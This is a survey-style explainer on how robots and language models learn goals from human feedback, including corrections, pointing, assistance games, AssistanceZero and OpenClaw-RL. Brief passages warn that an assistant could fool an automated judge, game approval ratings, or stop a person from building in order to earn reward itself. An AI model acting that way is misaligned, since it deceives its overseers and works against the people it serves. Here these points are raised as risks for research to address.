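In a simulated car race, people corrected the car with four buttons, each of which changed two parts of the action at once. "Forward", for example, meant more acceleration and less braking. Counting pressing nothing as an option, a person could send one of five messages per step, or at most 2.3 bits, which is more than a good/bad signal carries but less than exact steering. After about 75 minutes of corrections from an experienced teacher, the car's average score was 903, above the 900 that counts as solving the task.

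Krening's method appears under demonstrations at the agent's discretion, but its agent never asks for anything. At every step, the agent checks for spoken advice such as "go right". If there is any, the agent follows it immediately and keeps following it for a few seconds. If the program takes three steps per second and the advice lasts four seconds, one "go right" covers 12 steps. The agent stores the advice for every state it passes through during those steps and follows it there in future, until the person says something different. In states without advice, it learns from the environment reward by a form of Q-learning.

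The same group includes *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017), in which the agent trains on stored demonstrations before it acts, then on a mix of those and its own experience. The learning program influences how often it reuses the demonstrations, so there is some discretion, but nobody supervises the agent while it learns. Finally, the list contains the same DAgger paper twice, classified once as continuous and once as at the agent's discretion. Only the first description fits the basic version of DAgger, in which the supervisor labels every state the learner reaches.

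Taken literally, the claim is wrong about at least two of the works it cites. It can hold on a looser reading, in which a demonstration can be as short as one labelled action. "Go right" is then a demonstration in words, and a directional correction is a partial one. Poole and Lee report a similar division of human input into two main channels, advice and demonstrations, but their "advice" includes guidance as well as judgements of good and bad. Almost any signal fits into one of these two categories when they are defined this broadly.

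Even the looser version isn't true of the whole field. Before 2019, Thomaz and Breazeal had let players direct Sophie's attention with a right-click, and the robot Simon's developers had studied questions about which features of a task matter. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that each system accepts only the kinds of message its designer chose, with the meanings its designer gave them. For example, someone teaching with D-COACH's buttons can't point at a drawer, and Krening's agent couldn't use the sentence "those glasses belong to my mother". Woodward and colleagues make a similar criticism of preference comparisons, which they treat separately, saying that they restrict interaction to "a single modality".

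### Every signal as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, see much less of a divide between rewards, demonstrations and everything else. They treat almost anything a person does as evidence about what the person wants. To interpret it, the robot needs to know two things:

- the *choice set*: what else the person could have done;
- the *grounding function*, written ψ: which robot behaviour each of those options stands for.

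The robot then assumes that people tend to choose options that stand for good behaviour. If r is a possible reward function, the probability that the person chooses option c is

P(c | r) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At 0 the choice is random, and as β grows, the best option becomes almost certain. With two recordings to choose from and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

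Bayes' rule turns the person's choice into a belief about the reward function:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) × P(r)

Suppose the robot is moving a cup towards drawer 3, and the user switches it off. The robot considers all eight drawers equally likely. A cup in the right drawer is worth 1, a cup in a wrong drawer is worth −1 and stopping is worth 0. The user could have switched the robot off or done nothing. Switching it off stands for the arm stopping where it is, and doing nothing stands for the cup ending up in drawer 3. With β = 2,

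P(off | drawer 3 is right) = 1 / (1 + e²) = 0.12

P(off | drawer 3 is wrong) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 0.88

The probability that drawer 3 is right therefore falls from 12.5% to

(0.12 × 0.125) / (0.12 × 0.125 + 0.88 × 0.875) = 1.9%

and that of each other drawer rises to 14%. An off switch that was meant only to stop the robot has also taught it something.

Jeon and colleagues' method extends easily to pointing, a signal they don't analyse. The user can point at any of the eight drawers, and pointing at a drawer stands for putting the cup in it. If the user now points at drawer 6, the same two formulas raise its probability from 14% to 90%. The robot can combine the signals because both are evidence about the same reward function.

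The table shows how Jeon and colleagues treat some other signals.

| What the person does | What they could have done | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two recordings | Picked the other | The behaviour in that recording |
| Gives a demonstration | Demonstrated any other behaviour | The demonstrated behaviour |
| Says "good" or "bad" | Said the opposite | "Good": what the robot did. "Bad": what the person expected it to do |
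| Gives an instruction | Given any other instruction the robot knows | Any behaviour that fits the words, all equally likely |
| Leaves the room in some state | Left it in any other state | Any past behaviour that leads to that state |

In the third row, praise is a comparison with what the person expected, which fits the experiments with virtual dogs. In the last row, people don't need to communicate deliberately. For example, if a carpet on the shortest route is spotless, people have probably been walking around it, so the robot should too.

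The choice set matters most for instructions. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still. But if the person had wanted it to stand still, they would probably have said so, and a robot that compares the instruction with others the person could have given can infer that they want something else.

When several signals are available, a robot can also request the one it estimates will be most informative. In Jeon and colleagues' simulated grid worlds, demonstrations were best early on, when the robot had little information about the reward, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. The person's choice of signal can be informative as well. Someone who switches the robot off when they could have corrected it presumably saw a problem that a correction wouldn't have fixed.

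### What the robot must know beforehand

All this depends on the formula for how people choose. Reviewers for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, asked how well that formula describes real people and what happens if β is wrong. In the kitchen example, with β = 0.5 instead of 2, switching the robot off and pointing at drawer 6 raise that drawer's probability to only 29%. A robot that overestimates β will therefore draw too strong a conclusion from a careless gesture.

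Another reviewer called some of the conversions inefficient, since a robot that hears one instruction may have to consider every behaviour consistent with it. Two reviewers also noted that the paper didn't account for how much effort each signal takes from the person. One of them pointed out that driving is easy to demonstrate, whereas flying a helicopter is easier to judge than to do. This omission matters for Woodward and colleagues' argument, which is about effort as much as information. Jeon and colleagues reply in the published version that effort is easy to include when the robot decides what to ask for. It is easy to add to the formula, but someone still has to measure it.

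A wrong choice set can do more damage than a wrong β. Jeon and colleagues warn of this risk, which arises because the robot never sees the options a person had in mind. Suppose the user pointed at drawer 6 because the robot had left it open. The robot's model doesn't include pointing for that reason, so even with correct arithmetic it becomes 90% sure that cups belong there, although the user wasn't telling it where cups go.

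Metz and colleagues' classification gives an idea of how many such meanings a designer would have to anticipate. They surveyed 141 papers and describe feedback along nine dimensions:

- why the person gives it: to evaluate, to instruct, to describe, or for no purpose;
- whether it is explicit, like pressing a button, or implicit, like a gesture or a sentence;
- whether the person offers it or the agent asks;
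- whether it concerns one behaviour or compares several;
- whether it concerns a particular case, a general feature or the circumstances of the feedback itself;
- whether the person has seen the behaviour or imagines it;
- whether it covers a step, a stretch of behaviour, an episode or everything the agent does;
- how many different answers are possible;
- whether it is the only source of reward information.

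The first dimension shows most clearly what a system limited to rewards and demonstrations leaves out. Rewards evaluate and demonstrations instruct, but neither can easily express a description, such as "wooden surfaces need a special cleaner", which applies to many situations at once. They also leave out the grimace of a user who isn't trying to teach the robot anything. Pointing at a drawer is meant to instruct, just as a demonstration is, so a system that excludes it does so because of its form, not its purpose.

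Accepting a new form doesn't help if the translation function then discards most of the message. Metz and colleagues mention a simple way to handle speech, in which a classifier labels each remark as negative, neutral or positive. Krening used such a classifier to turn spoken criticism into good/bad signals. If the user says "No, the one under the kettle", the classifier passes on only −1, so the robot learns that drawer 3 was wrong but not which drawer is right.

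To use the rest of the sentence, the robot has to know what "the one" refers to and where the kettle is. In Jeon and colleagues' approach, the designer supplies that knowledge by specifying a choice set and a grounding function for each kind of signal. They acknowledge that some kinds of signal won't fit this approach. Woodward and colleagues propose instead that the agent learn what signals mean by practising many tasks with a partner who knows the goal.

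## What changes when people can communicate in other ways?

Woodward and colleagues tested their proposal in a simple ten-step game for two agents. Ten objects of two kinds lie on a grid of 25 squares. Both agents earn 1 when either collects an object of the right kind, and lose 1 for the wrong kind. Only one agent, the *principal*, knows which kind is right. The other, the *assistant*, has to work it out during the game.

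The agents can't send each other messages. At each step they move one square or stay still, and the program adjusts their policies only after the game ends. If the principal walks past a plum to reach a lemon, the assistant should start collecting lemons. The agents learned this rule over many practice games, because both earn more when the assistant follows it.

The table shows average scores for ten trained pairs on new arrangements of the objects.

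| | Principal moves freely | Each move by the principal costs 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal alone | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Principal and assistant | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Part of that due to the assistant | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| Pair whose assistant knows the right kind from the start | 4.9 | 4.0 |

When moving was heavily penalized, the principal did little more than make the goal clear and left the collecting to the assistant. Sometimes the principal didn't move at all, and the assistant learned from that too. An assistant without memory of earlier steps did much worse. It never collected anything when the principal could move without penalty, and it added only 1.3 to the score when moving was heavily penalized.

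In another version, the agents could see only the squares next to them. The assistant then followed the principal until it saw which kind of object the principal took, and went off to collect the rest.

The agents even developed a form of question and answer in a version of the game with one object on a small L-shaped board. In half the games the assistant already knew which kind of object was worth collecting, so the principal had little reason to volunteer the information. When the assistant didn't know, it moved to where the principal could see it. The principal then went to look at the object and took one more step towards it only if it was worth collecting. The assistant's move was a query in the sense used so far, but no designer had built a special action for it or fixed what the answer meant.

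### Ten people take the principal's place

The practice is useful only if the assistant also understands people. Woodward and colleagues asked ten people unfamiliar with the research to play 20 games as the principal with an assistant and 20 without one. They scored 4.2 on average with the assistant and 3.8 alone, while pairs of trained agents scored 4.6.

The gap between 4.2 and 4.6 came from the 12% of games in which the assistant misunderstood the person and collected the wrong fruit throughout. In the other games, people scored 4.7, level with the trained pairs. These averages imply a score of roughly 0.5 in the misunderstood games, although rounding makes the estimate imprecise. People whose assistant misunderstood them therefore did far worse than people playing alone.

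Woodward and colleagues explain that the assistant had adapted too closely to its training partner. For example, when agents saw only neighbouring squares, the two agents in a pair tended to take their first step in the same direction, but the direction differed from pair to pair, so a newcomer would not understand the habit. Poor play by the participants is a less likely explanation, since they scored almost as well alone as a trained principal did (3.8 compared with 3.9). Woodward and colleagues propose training each assistant with many partners, but left this for later work.

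The assistant needed no human reward or recorded demonstrations to help these ten people. But it had first played about four million practice games, in which a program computed the reward. The designer still has to write a reward for every practice task, and the tasks have to resemble what users will want. This preparation let a person communicate one bit, lemons or plums, which they could also have done with a button. The experiment compared the assistant with no help, so it didn't test whether teaching by movement takes less effort than teaching the same assistant by rewards or demonstrations.

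### A game in which only one player knows the goal

Woodward and colleagues' setup is a small *assistance game*, a model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016 under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it as follows. In each state s, the person takes an action a_H and the agent takes an action a_R. Both then receive the same reward,

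R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where θ stands for the goal, such as the right drawer. The person knows θ and the agent doesn't. The person's policy, π_H(a_H | s, θ), can therefore depend on the goal, whereas the agent's can depend only on the history h of states and actions so far. Together they try to maximize the expected discounted total of R, averaged over all the goals the person might have.

The agent learns about the goal from whatever the person does, whether pointing at a drawer, grabbing the arm or putting a cup away. As in Jeon and colleagues' approach, it applies Bayes' rule to a model of how people choose their actions. Unlike in that approach, the agent also chooses its own actions, partly for what they will reveal.

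In 2020, Rohin Shah and colleagues showed that the game can be simplified by fixing a model of the person, which makes the person part of the agent's environment. The agent then faces a partially observable Markov decision process, an ordinary decision problem with a hidden part, θ.

Solving that single problem combines learning about the goal with acting on it, whereas many systems first learn a reward function and then maximize it. Shah and colleagues argue that combining the two lets an agent ask only the questions that matter and do useful, safe work in the meantime.

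Suppose the robot holds a glass that belongs in drawer 6 or drawer 7. The right drawer is worth 1, the wrong one −1, and interrupting the user costs 0.1. If the robot's best guess is right with probability p, acting on it is worth

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

and asking first is worth 0.9. The robot should ask if p is below 0.95. If the glass would break in the wrong drawer, at a loss of 10, it should ask unless p is above 0.99. If the user doesn't mind which drawer it uses, there is nothing to ask. The same calculation covers both the question and the action, so the designer needs no separate rule for when to ask.

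If the user is on the phone, the robot can dry all the glasses and line them up on the counter, which is useful whichever drawer is right, then ask which one after the call. A system that finishes learning before it acts would have to wait or guess. However, the robot accounts only for the goals in its model. If the user hates having glasses on the counter, and no θ in the model allows for that, the robot will still line them up there.

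### A house the assistant has never seen

Finding the best policy for such a game is extremely hard, and earlier work used fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger game in a version of *Minecraft*, a computer game in which players build with blocks. The goal is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, and the person can see its plan but the assistant can't. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1 point.

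PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this. An assistant that doesn't know the plan gets most of its first blocks wrong, so the rewards most clearly discouraged building. AssistanceZero separates guessing the plan from acting on the guess. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search program uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions. Training uses the actual plan to correct the network's guesses.

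The search program also needs a realistic model of the person. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several and compared them with real players, who finished 80% of a house in ten minutes. Simulated players that simply maximized reward finished at least 99%. One trained by behaviour cloning finished only 41%, because its small errors accumulated. They chose a model that combined cloning and planning, trained on just 18 recorded sessions with five people. It finished 75% and predicted people's actions fairly well.

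In tests with this simulated player, the assistant cut the number of blocks the player had to place or remove from 245 to 179, and built about a quarter of the house itself. Real participants then built the same house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, and with the expert. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The imitator was a weak baseline, though, because the final stage of its training used only about nine sessions of the expert's help.

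Participants were most impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. When it built the walls too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks. AssistanceZero treats the removal as evidence about how high the wall should be, whereas a method that copies actions would learn only to remove those particular blocks. The reward comes from the plan, which the program has access to in training but the assistant has to infer in use. The person's action is never converted into a reward or a target to copy.

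For the same reason, the assistant has nothing to gain by making a bad wall look good. This is an advantage over training on people's approval, which an agent can win by influencing the person. However, it requires practice goals that a program can check. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that another language model could judge whether a conversation achieved a written goal. An assistant might then learn to fool the judge, as the model in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment did.

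Small changes to the shared reward can also undermine the protection. In one variant, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, to make learning easier. They warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant could earn more by stopping the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

People don't always know their own goal, either. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies a person who is still finding out which option they like. In its simulations, an assistant that took this into account usually helped, but one that assumed the person already knew what they liked could do worse than no assistant. If the user tries the green mug out of curiosity, a robot that treats every choice as a settled preference may put the blue one away for good.

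### Reading an action as a hint

A robot can also make mistakes by interpreting people too literally. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example with toy blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person wants either shape A or shape B. The next block has to go at the side for shape A, but can go at the side or on top for shape B.

Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 25% for shape A, and the person, who does want A, puts a block at the side. A literal robot assumes that people simply take any action that suits their goal. Someone who wants A would always choose the side, and someone who wants B would choose it half the time, so

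P(A | side) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 0.4

The robot still thinks B is more likely and completes it. The person has no better move, since a block on top would be even stronger evidence for B. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term, because nothing the person does can change the outcome. This happens whenever the robot initially gives A a probability below one third, however rational it assumes the person is.

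They propose that the robot assume the person is trying to be understood. Someone who wanted B would do better to put the block on top, because the literal robot would then be certain of the goal. A block at the side must therefore mean A. For games in which each goal can be matched with its own action in this way, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one exchange is enough to identify the goal, and that this strategy is optimal for the whole game.

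Other researchers object that such a robot depends more on whether the person means to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot gives people more control even when its assumptions are wrong. That is true for someone who knows how the robot interprets their actions, but someone who wants B and casually starts with the side block will get A.

### Agreeing on a code from scratch

The block example works because the person and the robot can each derive the same code by reasoning. If they can't, they have to find one by trial and error, as Woodward and colleagues' agents did. Suppose the person wants a cup from one of eight drawers every morning and makes one of eight gestures, and the robot then picks a drawer. The person could choose a gesture for each drawer in 8⁸ ways, and the robot could interpret the gestures in 8⁸ ways, which makes about 280 trillion combinations.

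Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, present learning algorithms for both players whose computing time doesn't explode in this way. Over T rounds, the pair is guaranteed to earn at least

(1 − 1/e) × (reward of the best possible code) − (a loss that grows as T^(3/4))

leaving out logarithmic factors. The factor 1 − 1/e is about 0.63. The loss per round shrinks as the game goes on, but slowly: halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players share a table beforehand that links sequences of the person's actions to policies for the robot, the loss grows only as T^(1/2), and halving it per round takes four times as many.

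Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% in every game, unless two classes of computational problem that most computer scientists think are different are in fact the same. This limit comes from the hardest games, so a particular household might do much better.

The theorem also requires a lot of the person, who has to follow an algorithm too. This algorithm plans for both players and rarely changes the plan, so that the robot has time to adapt. The robot also has to see the reward after every round. The user conveys their wishes through gestures, but the robot still relies on the reward to learn whether it understood them.

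### A reply becomes a score and a hint

Language spares people the trouble of inventing a code, because users and language models already share one. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, use it to retrain a model on the ordinary replies of its users. They work with OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that does tasks on a person's computer. Whenever the user replies to an answer, a second model, the judge, reads both and does two things:

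1. It rates the answer +1, −1 or 0. "That worked" suggests +1, and asking the same question again suggests −1.
2. It decides whether the reply contains a usable correction. If so, it condenses the correction into a short hint. "You should have checked the file first" becomes an instruction to check the file.

The rating works as a reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. To use the hint, the program adds it to the user's original request and calculates how probable each word of the answer would have been if the model had known the hint from the start. (Language models actually work with tokens, which can be parts of words.) If p is a word's original probability and q is its probability with the hint, the training signal for that word is

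p × log(q / p)

with the logarithm limited to the range from −1 to 1, so that no single word can dominate. The program calculates this for the four words that the model originally thought most probable at each position.

Suppose a user asks for no bold text. At the start of an answer, the model gives a bold heading a probability of 0.6 and a plain sentence 0.2. With the hint, the heading falls to 0.1 and the plain sentence rises to 0.7. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are −1.79 and 1.25, which the limit cuts to −1 and 1. Multiplying these by the original probabilities gives signals of −0.6 and +0.2, so training makes the heading less likely and the plain sentence more likely. A rating of −1 alone would have made the whole answer less likely, including the parts the user didn't object to.

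The reply ultimately becomes the two familiar signals, a reward and a set of target words much like a demonstration. But the user supplies neither directly. The model infers what it would have written had it understood, and learns from that.

Wang and colleagues tested the system with three simulated users, played by another language model. A student wanted homework that didn't look machine-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The table shows the average number of sessions before the model met a user's preference from its first response in three sessions in a row. Mem0 and Cognee store what the model has learned about the user and add it to later requests, without retraining the model.

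| | All three users share one model | One model per user |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Ratings only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Hints contain more information than ratings, but learning from hints alone was much slower, probably because many replies contain no correction. Combining the two worked best. For a single user, retraining the model was no faster than keeping notes. It was faster only when the three users shared a model, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the users' related preferences. Sharing a model might hinder learning when users' preferences conflict, but the experiment didn't include such users.

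The preferences were also easy to recognise. An answer counted as detailed if it had at least 100 tokens, and as friendly if it contained a phrase such as "well done!" The results show that a model can pick up habits of style from conversation. They give little evidence about how it would handle subtler corrections, or real people, who may repeat a question because they were distracted.

The system relies on the judge to interpret language, rather than on a button's fixed meaning, so the judge's mistakes become training data. Hint quality also matters. In a test with a larger model, the system took 12.5 sessions when it chose the candidate hint that best fitted what the model was already inclined to write, and 16.1 when it chose at random. Choosing hints this way keeps training stable, but it favours hints that are easy for the model to follow, which may not capture what the user meant.

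Wang and colleagues also warn that misleading or malicious replies could corrupt the model, and that a model trained on someone's conversations may contain private information. The rating still depends on the user's reaction, so a model could learn to please users rather than help them, as it can when trained on thumbs-up ratings.

### Telling a robot what was wrong

When a user takes over a robot arm, the movement shows what to do instead but not why. If the user lifts a mug over the coffee machine, the robot can't tell whether the mug was too low, too close or tilted, but the user could explain this in a few words.

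One way to use spoken words is to turn them into labels. *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) divides the robot's policy in two. An upper policy produces something like an instruction in language, and a lower one turns it into movement. Spoken corrections improve the upper policy, so a remark such as "a bit to the left" can serve as a demonstration of what to do next. The correction helps only if the lower policy has already learned to move slightly to the left.

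Another system, OLAF, uses a vision-language model to turn the person's words into a better action for each moment before the takeover. Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) rebuilt OLAF for comparison in *OOPSIERECOVER* and found that it generally did worse than copying the person's movements, because the actions the model chose were often inaccurate. The model may interpret the words correctly but still get the distance the gripper has to move wrong.

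Bahety and colleagues' own system turns the correction into a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. A person takes over, fixes the problem and describes it, for example "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". A vision-language model then writes a small program with three parts:

cost = gate × (correction + λ × task)

The gate is 1 when the advice applies and 0 otherwise, the correction term measures how badly the robot is violating the advice, and the task term keeps the robot working towards its goal. λ sets the balance between the correction and task terms. For the mug, the gate might be 1 within 20 cm of the plate, and the correction term the mug's tilt. Away from the plate, the robot can tilt the mug freely.

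The program's gate and correction terms must give higher values just before a recorded takeover than during the person's correction. If they don't, the vision-language model revises the program. The system sets a threshold from the lowest value it recorded just before a takeover while the gate was on. In later attempts, when the value rises above the threshold, the robot's usual policy, which stays unchanged, proposes several movements and the system picks the one with the lowest predicted value.

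In a simulated task of setting a mug under a coffee machine, this method reached 84% success after eight corrections, while a version of HG-DAgger with at least as many corrections reached 28%. On three tasks with a real robot arm, with three to six corrections each, it completed 61% of the stages on average, compared with 35% for the next best method. The program for avoiding the coffee machine's steam handle, learned from a single correction, prevented the collision in all ten new test scenes.

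The system outperforms HG-DAgger because it reuses the reason for a correction in places where repeating the exact movement would be wrong. But it had unusual help in simulation, where it used the simulator's own physics to predict what each movement would do. On the real arm it relied on a simpler model, and its lead over the uncorrected robot was not statistically clear when the scenes were familiar but the objects were in new positions.

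Several programs can fit the same few takeovers. If every correction involves a white mug, "keep mugs upright" and "keep white objects upright" both pass the checks, and the system depends on the vision-language model to propose the sensible one. Bahety and colleagues acknowledge that passing the checks doesn't guarantee that a program captures what the person meant. The programs also describe only positions and shapes visible to the cameras. A user who says "not so hard, you'll crack it" is talking about force, which these programs can't explicitly represent.
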